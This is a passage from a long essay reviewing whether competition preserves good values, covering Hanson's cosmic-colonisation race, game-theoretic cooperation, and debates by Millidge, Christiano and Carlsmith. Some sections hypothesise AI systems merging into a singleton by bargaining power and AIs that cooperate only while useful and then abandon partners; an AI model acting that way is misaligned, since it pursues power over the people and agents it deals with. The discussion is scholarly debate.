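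Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. In the mailing-list discussion *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) gave the example of seeds that grow faster in comets than in asteroids, which might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. Colonists would leave most starlight and most stellar mass unused, because projects large enough to collect them would take too long to return the resources put into them.

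The name "burning the cosmic commons" therefore suggests more destruction than the model contains. Colonists at the frontier put nearly all the resources they can quickly use into moving forward, but they leave behind much that slower settlers could live on. Whether the race ruins the long-term future depends largely on who settles there after them.

A second wave of settlers might follow the first. Soon after the paper appeared, the mailing-list reader Eugene Leitl (1998, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*) objected that mutations would turn some pioneers into squatters, and that other squatters would soon follow. He thought a single squatter could multiply across a galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and build structures on the scale of stars. Hanson (1998) replied that this was plausible but that he had not modelled it, and he was unsure how much such beings would mutate. When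 another reader, Hal Finney, raised a similar point the following year, Hanson agreed that there might be second, third and fourth waves, and that life would eventually fill everything.

The original paper includes a rough test of when slower waves can be ignored. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave that starts from the same place at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed covers about half as much space. If the second wave is much slower than that, it has not yet reached most of the volume the first has covered, and Hanson's predictions about that volume may hold. This would help an astronomer predict what a settled region looks like at a given time. It offers less support for the belief that the race decides what the universe finally contains, since slower settlers with quite different values could arrive later and stay.

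Some colonists might also never leave. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter that restates the model in words, Hanson points out that a line of colonists could stay competitive while occasionally leaving a tiny share of its resources behind. A few colonists who stopped racing outward could then develop their own oasis and resettle the deserted ones nearby. He thinks some would probably do this, turning a dead region into a lively one. He also assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion takes, so the first colonists to stay would be very hard to remove.

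Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson infers that the habits of those who stay could be somewhat arbitrary. This makes the fate of good values harder to predict than the wildfire image implies. The people who filled most of the settled universe would descend from racers but would no longer be racing, and the model does not determine whether they would take up art or kindness again. Hanson adds that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of stay-put behaviour over others, but does not work out which.

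### What astronomers should see

Hanson wrote the 1998 paper partly to explain why space looks empty. If other civilisations had been expanding for billions of years, we might expect to see signs of them, but a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that less than 1 per cent of each star's light was being intercepted. In his model, a wave of settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago, missed the solar system, and left nearly everything we can see in place.

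He draws four predictions from this idea:

- Somewhere, perhaps very far away, there should be a wall of new settlement where the frontier is now.
- Resources that support very fast growth should be missing nearby, even where ordinary physical processes ought to have produced them.
- There may be rubbish where those resources used to be, including abandoned mines and launchers.
- Astronomers may find the remains of seeds that failed in flight, or exhaust from their engines.

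Some of these would be hard to check. Astronomers would need to know how fast the best possible technology could grow on a resource to recognise that it is missing. The wall might be too far away to see, and colonists who recycled well would leave little rubbish.

Six months after announcing the paper, Hanson explained the same empty sky differently in *The Great Filter* (1998). He expects expanding life to fill nearly every niche and visibly change the places it settles. Since nothing we can see looks altered, he concludes that no such expansion has reached us, and that some step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely unlikely. In this account, competition still drives colonists to grow as fast as possible, but they do not leave large quiet regions behind.

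The later view also appears in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which models "grabby" civilisations that expand steadily and visibly change the space they control. If these civilisations spread slowly, their territories should appear large in our sky, but if they spread at close to light speed, anyone near enough to see them would probably have been overrun already. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if there are any, expand very fast.

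The inference depends on settlement being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines might still be spreading quietly. It recommends looking for alien artefacts and faint signs of technology as well as enormous structures. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence about the race, because we could see one if a destructive wave of settlement had already passed us, if quiet machines were already here, or if nobody nearby had ever set out.

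### The crucial era

The 1998 model begins after coordination has failed. In a 2008 chapter, Hanson asks when that failure would happen. He imagines a strong central government that, for a million years, ensured that all colonists had nearly the same personality and kept their neighbours and descendants from changing. If that personality preferred slow settlement, settlement would be slow. The colonists' behaviour would then depend on their values and little on selection.

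Whether anything like this is possible depends on what he calls a crucial era, which starts when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes feasible. While the central economy near Earth is still growing and innovating rapidly, a group that leaves without permission can expect richer and more advanced pursuers to overtake it. As growth and innovation slow, pursuers lose that advantage, because they have the same technology as the colonists ahead of them and cannot exceed the speed of light. Long-range weapons are little help, because distant targets can move unpredictably. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, neither threats nor rewards from the centre can change what happens at the frontier.

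In the first version of the model, colonists who want their descendants to stay ahead should not leave home in earnest until growth there slows. In the second, slowing growth weakens the centre's hold over those who leave. Together, the two versions imply that the race would become worth joining at about the time it became difficult to stop. A government that waited for the first serious launches before acting might therefore act too late.

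Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes a similar case against relying on punishment after the fact, since nearby galaxies might not learn of an offence for millions of years. It proposes installing an enforcer on every probe before it leaves. Forethought is less sure that a race would waste much, but warns that in the worst case a race could consume much of the future's value and favour locusts, the agents Carlsmith describes as wanting expansion for its own sake.

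*Against the Empire* (2008), a critique of the idea that advanced civilisations naturally expand, treats Hanson's scenario as almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansionism. It argues that if humans can foresee such a result this early in their development, they have every reason to avoid it. It also doubts that interstellar travel will ever be cheap. Hanson would reply to the first point that foresight has to be nearly universal. In *The Great Filter* he argues that a few individuals are enough to fill an empty niche, even if everyone else is uninterested, and gives the example of imperial China, which closed itself to exploration while rival peoples in Europe kept exploring.

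Hanson makes only modest claims for the scenario. In the 2008 chapter he gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He neither recommends that future nor warns against it. Life at the frontier would be about as hard as it has been for most humans in history, with few luxuries, but he thinks the colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in it.

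### Could colonists police the frontier themselves?

Once the crucial era had passed, only colonists near the frontier could enforce property rights there. Within a week of the paper's announcement, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested to Hanson that they might do so by attacking the descendants of anyone who had seized an oasis illegally. He also suggested that large stretches of the frontier might belong to colonists with a common ancestry who respected one another's claims.

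Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that property rights could only slow settlement, because without them it already moves at the fastest sustainable speed. Someone who ignored the rules could therefore get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because the police would have to travel faster than a population can sustain. If only half of each generation were replaced at that speed, for example, a ten-generation chase would have to begin with about 1,000 seeds for every one that finished it. Offenders who stayed ahead might not care that those behind them had declared them outlaws.

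He granted that shared ancestry might make rules easier to enforce within a region. But each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours, so the pressure for maximum speed would remain. Dai (1998) then asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders. If regions concentrated their resources there, their interiors might stay relatively untouched, which could also explain why we have not noticed a wave of settlement. Hanson (1998) doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, and said somebody would have to work out a model.

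Simple geometry supports Hanson on speed. If a region advances along a flat frontier at 90 per cent of its neighbours' speed, they can spread sideways into the empty space ahead of it, and their border moves across its path at about 44 per cent of their full speed. Even a small delay could eventually leave the region enclosed. Dai's suggestion about interiors is harder to dismiss. Every interior oasis was once ahead of the frontier, so it would survive only if the region could pass it by at that time without being encircled. A region wide enough to be safe from encirclement for a long time might manage this, particularly if it settled its borders first. Neither Hanson nor Dai calculated how wide it would have to be.

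Hanson did not know how to predict what colonists would do if property rights could be enforced, because their own values would then affect their behaviour. Without such rights, selection alone determines behaviour at the frontier, so an economist can predict it without knowing what anyone wants. The 1998 paper's conclusion leaves property rights and other coordination among colonies to later research, along with attitudes to risk, changes in colonists' values, and uneven conditions between the stars.

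By 2008 Hanson had come to think that the race might produce some cooperation. A very intense contest could favour what he calls threads, groups of related colonists who follow one path outwards over many generations. Members of a thread would keep outsiders and predators away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, so such collisions would waste resources only along the thread's outer surface. The threads that did this best would slowly take over more of the frontier.

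## The case that competition produces cooperation

Hanson's threads of related colonists gain an advantage by cooperating. Millidge argues more generally that cooperation is one of the best ways to compete, and that competition therefore created many of the values people fear it will destroy. Other writers extend the argument to states and the whole history of life.

### Why meeting again matters

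Suppose Anna and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single game, each does better by defecting, as with the fishing boats.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that they will meet again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If Anna always cooperates, she can expect to earn

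3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

If she defects now, she earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, that is, when *w* is at least one half.

| Chance of meeting again | Anna's total if she cooperates | Anna's total if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
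| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Waiting to defect later doesn't help a player, because she faces the same choice in every round. But if both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it because neither can retaliate afterward. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect from the start.

Permanent retaliation is also fragile, since one mistake ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving strategy, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton analysed it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* in 1981. But forgiveness weakens the deterrent. Anna could defect once and then return to cooperation while the other player retaliates, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. With these payoffs,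 tit-for-tat deters her only if the chance of meeting again is at least two thirds.

Universal defection is stable too, so cooperation needs some way to start. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that a small cluster of cooperators can start it. If *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each from their meetings, two defectors earn 10 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 9. The tit-for-tat players therefore do better than the defectors around them once more than one in 21 of their meetings are with each other.

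Relatives who live close together could form such a cluster, and kinship itself also favours helping. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) explains that selection favours helping relatives when their relatedness is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, selection favours helping a full sibling, whose relatedness is one half, but not a cousin, whose relatedness is one eighth. Reputation can also favour cooperation, if the chance of knowing how someone has treated others is greater than *c*/*b*. Nowak's other mechanisms include networks of neighbours and competition between groups. Punishment can increase cooperation, but he does not count it as a separate mechanism, because models of punishment depend on one of the others to explain why anyone would bear the cost of punishing.

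### Millidge's case for competition

Millidge considers a future in which perhaps trillions of AI systems compete and none dominates. He doubts that they would all become identical power maximisers, because ocean plankton face extreme competition in a fairly uniform environment, and no single species has replaced the rest. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it cannot be good at everything, and each new species creates openings for others.

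One cause of this variety is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. As a species spreads, its rivals gain more from adapting to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares this to weaker parties uniting against someone who is about to take over.

This process preserves variety without favouring the kinds people would want to keep. In a standard model, animals compete for food worth 4 points. "Hawks" fight for it and "doves" share it or retreat. When two hawks meet, one wins the food and the other loses 10 points through injury, so each loses 3 on average. Hawks do well while they are rare among doves, but they stop spreading once they make up 40 per cent of the population. Both kinds then persist, and every animal gains 1.2 points per meeting on average, compared with 2 if all were doves.

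Millidge also argues that particular values have competitive uses. Affection and friendship help animals because friends support each other in trouble. Anger motivates animals to punish cheats. Envy and a sense of fairness help prevent gaps in power so large that one individual could ignore everyone else. He explains play and curiosity as ways of exploring and learning, which could be useful even to an animal with no partners.

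Human societies built more abstract values on these drives, and each generation taught and refined them. Millidge considers liberalism a good example because it lets people who disagree live and trade together. He notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and he expects societies of AIs to develop something similar. Language models already understand these values well because they learn from human writing.

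The evidence for this convergence is limited. Many of the animals in which people recognise affection are mammals, which share ancestors with humans and care for helpless young, so they are weaker evidence about minds that do neither. The liberal societies of that period also had colonies and early industry, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success came from liberalism.

### Slack as drift

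Millidge disagrees with Alexander about the effects of slack, meaning relief from selection. When selection weakens, traits change at random, and most random changes to a well-adapted creature make it work less well. He thinks this usually produces something strange that people would not value either. In his view, kindness and love came from strong selection for cooperation, not from slack.

This is a better account of where values come from than of what people need to enjoy them. A worker with a free afternoon can spend it with friends or make music, acting on desires that evolution and culture have already supplied rather than at random. Over many generations, those desires might drift. One reader of the talk accepted that slack does not reliably produce goodness, but said that competition does not either. A reply defending the talk conceded this, and claimed only that competition can produce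 goodness and did so in human evolution.

### Conditions that AIs might not meet

Millidge lists six conditions under which he expects cooperation to produce values like ours. He doubts that AIs would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system might become much stronger than the rest |
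| Gains from trade | Both sides can benefit from a deal | Systems that each pursue a single goal for a very long time might have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to deter it | Systems that can read one another's minds might make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Past behaviour affects future treatment | AIs might remember far more than people do |
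| Communication | Parties can negotiate and make plans | AIs might share thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | General rules such as "do not steal" save effort | AIs might calculate whether to cheat in each case |

He notes that being stronger than any other system is very different from being stronger than all the others combined. Coalitions still matter until one system reaches that second level of strength.

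AIs might also merge. Millidge argues that empires stop growing partly because rulers must rely on generals and officials with aims of their own. An AI could avoid this problem by sending a copy of itself. AIs might therefore cooperate far more closely than people do and combine into enormous minds, perhaps ending in a singleton. He thinks such a mind would need values with broad appeal, because other AIs would otherwise refuse to join. One reader pointed out that the terms could instead reflect bargaining power, in which case the merged mind would have no reason to be kind. For example, a mind that wants paperclips might absorb a much weaker one that wants staples by promising to give staples 1 per cent of its concern, and both might prefer this to fighting.

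### From rival states to a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that rivalry between states will eventually produce a world state, a single authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, but would have to obey common decisions about the use of force. Wendt guesses that this will happen within a century, though his argument does not depend on the date.

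Fear is part of what pushes states to unite. Each state arms itself because it cannot trust its neighbours, and the neighbours copy any weapon that gives it an advantage. War becomes more destructive, so it takes a larger political unit to keep people safe. Wendt does not think fear is enough to unite states, because nuclear powers can deter each other and remain separate, and states that would all benefit from a common authority may not trust one another enough to create one.

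He therefore adds a desire for recognition, which means that others accept you as someone with rights. Following the philosopher Hegel, he argues that a master cannot get satisfying recognition from a slave, because the master does not respect the slave's opinion. People and groups who lack recognition will also struggle for it when they can. These pressures move the world through five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
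|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on conquest | States conquer one another or exhaust themselves preparing for war |
| Society of states | One another's right to exist, but not an end to war | War becomes more costly, and citizens resist dying in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave and rearm |
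| World state | Equal rights that a common authority enforces | Wendt expects only temporary breakdowns |

Wendt calls the move beyond collective security the hardest step in his argument. Great powers can protect themselves and have much to lose from common rules. He expects them to join because smaller powers will unite against them, while weaker states and armed groups will gain more destructive weapons. But a great power that felt threatened might try to disarm its challengers, and a war with such weapons could end the process.

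As evidence of a trend, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he wrote. Decolonisation increased the number of states in the twentieth century, but he argues that this also supports his theory because people must gain recognition as separate nations before they will freely join something larger. His theory is hard to test because he counts both mergers and separations as progress, particularly since he treats every reversal as temporary.

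If Wendt is right, competition would lead to equal treatment as well as peace. A despotic world state would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition, so only one that treated people as equals could last. However, he admits that unequal societies can survive for long periods, and a world government would have no foreign rivals to help its rebels. The argument also assumes that people will always want recognition. If competition changed what the competitors wanted, as Assadi fears, they might stop struggling for it.

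### Larger and larger cooperatives

In *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, Frank (2009) describes how increasingly cooperative groups shaped the history of life, from genes working together in cells to insect colonies. John Stewart, an evolution researcher in Brussels, thinks selection drives this trend and expects it to continue. According to a chapter in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), larger cooperatives have an advantage because they command more resources and can survive a wider range of challenges.

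The main obstacle to cooperation is free riders, who take its benefits without contributing. Stewart (2017), in *Evolutionary Possibilities*, argues that kinship and reciprocity can support only simple cooperation because they do not reliably exclude free riders or reward people in proportion to their contributions. Complex cooperation needs what he calls a manager, which can punish free riders and support useful members. A government does this when it prosecutes tax evaders and pays for an army. The manager lives on part of what the group produces, so it usually benefits when the group does well.

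Members of a tribe can manage one another through norms they have all learned, without a separate person or institution as manager. Stewart warns that this may leave them less freedom than a government would, because people who challenge a norm look like free riders and the others punish them.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a trend toward complexity would appear even if selection did not favour it. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could only extend its range toward greater complexity. Most bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years and remain extremely successful. In *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, Stewart (2019) replies that the advantages of cooperation provide the driving force that earlier theories of progress lacked. He says bacteria have stayed separate because no suitable form of management has emerged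 among them, and he expects human organisations to absorb more and more bacteria.

This answers Gould only in part. Stewart himself calls the emergence of complex cooperation extremely rare, which suggests that selection favours it once it exists but does not steadily push all life toward it. Management also aligns members with their group's goals, whatever those are, so a well-managed army may cooperate to conquer its neighbours.

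Stewart expects the next step to be a cooperative society covering the whole planet, but admits that competition on Earth will not produce it the way it produced smaller cooperatives. Smaller cooperatives competed with one another, and the more cooperative ones won. There can be only one global society at a time, so people would have to build it deliberately. Competition between planets might favour those that had built such a society, but it could not help humanity build one. Stewart's theory therefore gives no assurance that competition will solve the problems for which Alexander and Bostrom want a single authority.

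### Cooperation can be cruel

Repeated games can sustain many outcomes besides the friendly one. These outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy (*Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* gives a more formal definition). The folk theorem, a group of results about such games, starts with the minimum each player could be sure of earning if everyone else tried to keep that player's earnings as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this is 1 per round, since Anna can always defect. Broadly, any possible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than this minimum can be an equilibrium if the players are likely enough to meet again.

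The post it explains, jessicata's *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, gives an extreme example. A hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius. Every ten seconds, the temperature becomes the average of their settings. They feel the heat, but it doesn't physically harm them. Everyone would prefer 30 degrees, but all of them choose 99. If anyone disobeys, they all choose 100 in the next round.

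A prisoner who set the dial to 30 would lower the temperature to 98.31 degrees for one round. In the next round, with everyone else at 100, it would be at least 99.3. If the prisoner gave in and also chose 100, the temperature would be 100 degrees for that round and then return to 99. The rebel therefore gains about 0.7 degrees in one round and loses a full degree in the next. As long as the chance of another round is at least 0.7, nobody can gain by rebelling alone.

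*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* argues that the original arrangement is not robust. Two rebels who kept their dials at 30 would hold the temperature at 98.6 degrees even while everyone else punished them, which is better than 99. If the rule demanded 80 degrees, at least 29 prisoners would have to rebel to gain this way. One reader simulated agents that started with random strategies and learned by trial and error. In all ten runs, everyone settled on 30 degrees, but the runs did not test whether agents who started in the bad equilibrium could escape. Another reader suggested making the arrangement more stable by letting prisoners accept a little harm to themselves in order to hurt a particular rebel a lot, and punishing those who refused to do so.

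The folk theorem also allows outcomes in which one side benefits from mistreating the other. This makes it harder to dismiss than the heat example alone, which some readers considered a mathematical curiosity because nobody benefits from the heat. Anna could insist on defecting every second round while Ben always cooperates, earning her an average of 4 per round and him 1.5. If Ben refused, she would defect forever and he could earn only 1 per round, so he puts up with it.

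The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible but not which are likely. Competition between groups might eliminate a society that tortured everyone for no benefit, since its neighbours would have more energy for other things. It is less likely to eliminate cruelty that gives a society an advantage, such as forced labour that supports a strong army.

### Those with little to offer

Ben's threat to retaliate protects him only if retaliation would hurt Anna. In the first example, she gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in every later round, so an even chance of meeting again is enough to stop her. If Ben were much weaker and his retaliation made her lose only 0.1 per round, the chance of meeting again would have to be above 95 per cent. If she could replace everything he provides, repetition would not protect him at all.

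Several readers of Millidge's talk raised this problem. One noted that humans cooperate with other humans of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Another shared Bostrom's view that a world containing only companies would be worthless, however well they kept their agreements. Cooperation among AIs might similarly leave out humans, or involve no conscious beings.

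Millidge suggests making as many AIs as possible share at least some human values, so that they would unite against those that did not. He also hopes that direct links between brains and computers will let people take part in the AIs' society. Both proposals could help, but people would have to act early, while they still have enough influence. Neither proposal is evidence that competition would protect people who had already lost that influence.

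### Would minds that can copy themselves need friends?

Other readers denied that competition among advanced AIs would select for friendship and play at all. One argued that evolution could have made humans cooperate in many ways, and that a different species of sociable toolmakers could have instincts as unlike ours as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's. Affection helped our ancestors, but it is not necessarily the best solution for every competitor. An AI that acquired more computer chips could run more copies of itself and use them to acquire still more chips, without needing to win allies or raise children.

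Another objection concerns the reason for cooperating. A person may help a friend because they care about the friend or because they expect something in return. One critic of Millidge's talk argued that replacing moral rules with calculation does not take superhuman intelligence. People often drop habits that are no longer useful, as when they switch to a better appointment calendar. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful could abandon its partners as soon as cooperation stopped being useful. It could also explore and experiment because it calculated that this would help, without being curious or enjoying play.

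This is a serious problem for the claim that competition preserves friendship, since people value friends who would stay even with nothing to gain. Genuine loyalty may still have a competitive advantage. If AIs can inspect one another's motives, they might prefer partners who would not betray them even when they could gain by it. That would favour minds that value their partners for their own sake, but binding commitments might provide the same security without any affection. Whether competition favours affection or commitments would depend partly on whether AIs can write commitments that cover unforeseen situations.

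## The case that good values can compete on equal terms

Friendship, leisure and kindness might survive a long competition even if they never helped anyone win it. People who care about them could compete as hard as everyone else, secure a share of the world's resources, and then spend it on what they value. This hope assumes that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy for gaining influence, and so have no inherent disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano examined that premise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If it holds, agents with good values who begin with two thirds of all resources should end with about two thirds, and can decide later how to use them.

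The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which both players can make the same moves and an extra mark never hurts. If the second player had a plan that always won, the first player could mark any square and then follow that plan as if they had gone second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such plan exists.

Christiano's assumption extends the idea to rivals who want different things. Carlsmith's example is a contest between someone who wants happy lives and a machine that wants paperclips. Both need energy, materials and security, so they can behave identically until they start making happy lives or paperclips.

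### Why selection might favour patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argued that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who wants something for the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack. If Anna wants a universe full of happy people and Ben wants one full of copies of himself, Anna will expand as Ben does, or join with others to stop him, rather than start by making people happy while he takes everything else.

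Christiano thinks selection favours patience instead. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own more. People who care what their government looks like in a century will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs on this year's disputes. In a thousand years, the most influential values would be those of people who had cared about what happened that far ahead, whatever outcome they wanted.

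Competition has not worked this way in the past, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals do not plan for distant goals, so selection has relied on short-sighted drives that happen to lead to survival and offspring. Parents also cannot pass on their values exactly. Foundations have the same problem because they can grow only by hiring staff, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Christiano expects both limits to weaken if people can build machines or organisations that plan far ahead and reproduce their aims accurately.

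Patient agents need not be kind, so his argument also depends on what people want for the distant future. He thinks these preferences mostly resemble people's stated moral views, partly because people reason about distant things in more socially approved ways. By his own standards, the result of a bargain among these preferences might be ten times worse than his ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

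*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) challenges this premise with a simple model in which a group's share of the population grows if it spreads faster than average. Altruists who care about the distant future start with 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 per time step, while everyone else has short-term aims and spreads at a rate of 1. After ten steps, the altruists make up about 60 per cent. Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but want something terrible. They start with 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists now peak at just over 20 per cent, when the fanatics already make up half the population, and then dwindle.

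Crawford chose these rates for illustration and grants that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for long. In another version, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, and each spreads at 0.8 the rest of the time. Altruists who spread at a steady 1.5 can outnumber them all. The model shows that selection for patience could favour patient fanatics as easily as patient altruists, but the outcome depends on the rates chosen, so it does not predict who will win.

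Hanson agrees with Christiano about the direction of selection. *Long Views Are Coming* notes that farmers had to learn to save grain for winter, and organisations today can manage modest plans lasting a few years. Hanson expects continued competition to favour planning over much longer periods, and would welcome this because the future would no longer be neglected.

So far, however, patient investors have not won out. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson points out that investments have long earned more than the rate at which economies grow. A family, religion or nation that cared about the distant future could keep reinvesting and buy influence over it cheaply, yet few do. One possible explanation is genetic. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so selection favours parents who value a child's gain about half as much as their own. With 28 years between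 generations, this means discounting the future by about 2.5 per cent a year. Another explanation is that people make bad long-term plans and steal from long-lived funds. Hanson leans towards a third, that cultures have not yet found reliable ways to plan that far ahead, which would mean that patient investment has barely been tried.

### What it costs to spend early

Suppose two lineages start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows at 5 per cent a year. The other spends a little each year on music and on care for its weaker members, and grows at 4.95 per cent. After *t* years, its share of their combined resources is

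1 / (1 + (1.05/1.0495)^*t*)

The table also shows what happens if it gives up ten times as much growth.

| Years | Share if it grows at 4.95 per cent | Share if it grows at 4.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 1,000 | 38 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 3,300 | 17 per cent | About 1 in 7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.8 per cent | Practically nothing |

A lineage can therefore lose nearly everything through a sacrifice too small to notice in a lifetime. If it defers its spending so that it too grows at 5 per cent, it keeps half. If growth ends after 1,000 years and both lineages can hold what they have, the lineage that spent a little keeps its 38 per cent permanently and can go on spending without losing any more.

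Physical limits make the last row unlikely, since a single atom growing at 5 per cent a year would become a galaxy's worth of atoms in about 3,300 years. Slower growth could last longer, but the outcome depends on the fraction of its growth that a lineage gives up and how much growth is still to come. Small luxuries might therefore be sustainable even in a long race, but large ones would not be.

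Deferral requires the generations that save to go without, so it suits people who want the universe to be good eventually more than it suits people who want good lives for those now alive. It also requires the competition to end, because no one can safely start spending while rivals can take resources from anyone who stops reinvesting.

The savers must also still want the same things when the competition ends. As long as a patient altruist and a pure expander behave alike, selection favours neither, but it also does not protect the altruist's values from random change. If each generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the original aim, only about 37 per cent of lineages would still have it after 1,000 generations.

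Hanson expects a less neutral result. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously want more descendants, because a clear goal guides action better in varied conditions than our present mix of habits and desires. A patient altruist can have an equally clear goal, so this prediction does not count against them. Hanson's warning about spending is harder to answer. Someone who builds a useful bridge with resources that could have supported their own lineage helps people today but leaves fewer descendants inclined to build bridges. The altruist can avoid this only by putting off nearly all such gifts.

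### Shared waste and real disadvantage

Carlsmith distinguishes waste that hurts both sides from a real conflict of aims, and patience might not solve either problem. The altruist and the paperclip machine might both burn fuel to reach the same galaxies first, which Carlsmith calls a negative-sum contest, but each would gain from an agreement to slow down. He hopes better technology will make such agreements easier to trust.

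Carlsmith's main example of how the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is locusts, agents that burn resources for the sake of it. They might have an advantage that good agents cannot copy without giving up what they value. If burning most of a galaxy gets a locust to the next one 1 per cent sooner, the altruist can keep up only by destroying the material it wanted to use for happy lives. The paperclip machine would face the same problem, since it wants the metal for paperclips.

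Carlsmith compares a locust to a program that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating with such a program only hurts the other player, because the program will defect anyway. If attacking is easy enough in space, locusts could also force everyone else into an arms race, and they would enjoy building the weapons.

This argument depends on what the locust wants. An expander that cared about how much it ended up controlling would want to avoid waste and could bargain, much as the paperclip machine could. A locust might also respond to threats, but only if its opponents kept pace with it in strength. Carlsmith accepts that he chose the rival to suit the argument. He took behaviour that others would agree to stop and supposed that someone wants it for its own sake. Competition might never produce such an agent.

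Selection could lead towards full locusts by small steps, though. Carlsmith expects agents to gain an advantage whenever they start to want power, growth or resources for their own sake. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, so a trait that wins in one setting may lose in another.

### Other ways to lose

Carlsmith lists several other possible disadvantages. The most familiar is that a good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. Repeated dealings reward honesty, but an agent that wins a final contest by cheating doesn't have to fear retaliation.

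Sometimes the most effective method is the harm that good agents want to prevent. If tyranny or forced labour gave a society the greatest power, a good society could copy that method only by adopting the practices it opposed. The success of liberal countries is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith considers a century of evidence too little to rule out more effective and less pleasant systems. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial and post-industrial economies. That advantage might disappear once human labour no longer has economic value.

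Good agents may also have people to protect. A machine that cares about nobody can move its factories or survive poisoned air, while humans need food, shelter and a narrow range of temperatures. Good agents must spend resources meeting these needs, and an enemy can threaten the humans to extract concessions.

Some values may also be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits. Crawford notes that fanatical movements often offer a simple message and a strong sense of belonging, and that they recruit best when people are frightened. But he thinks careful altruists may reason better and find allies more easily.

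An agent can gain an advantage by being incautious, even when this is a mistake by its own standards. One agent might stop to find out whether a profitable new technology causes suffering, while another never considers the question. Crawford argues that people who care about the distant future have particular reasons to hesitate. They care about the scale of a disaster, know that their predictions may be wrong, and suspect they might revise their values after more thought. Meanwhile, someone with short-term aims may rebuild a country's institutions for personal benefit and affect the distant future without caring about it.

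An audience member objected that many of these disadvantages could apply to either side, since a bad agent might also have rules it refuses to break or fragile creatures it wants to protect. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason for hope. His list shows where a rival could gain an edge, but it does not establish that good values lose on average.

### Can values be separated from competition?

Carlsmith also lists indifference to value drift, the change in an agent's aims over time. An agent that does not care what its successors want saves the effort of checking them. The patient strategy, however, needs an aim that lasts through many generations of successors.

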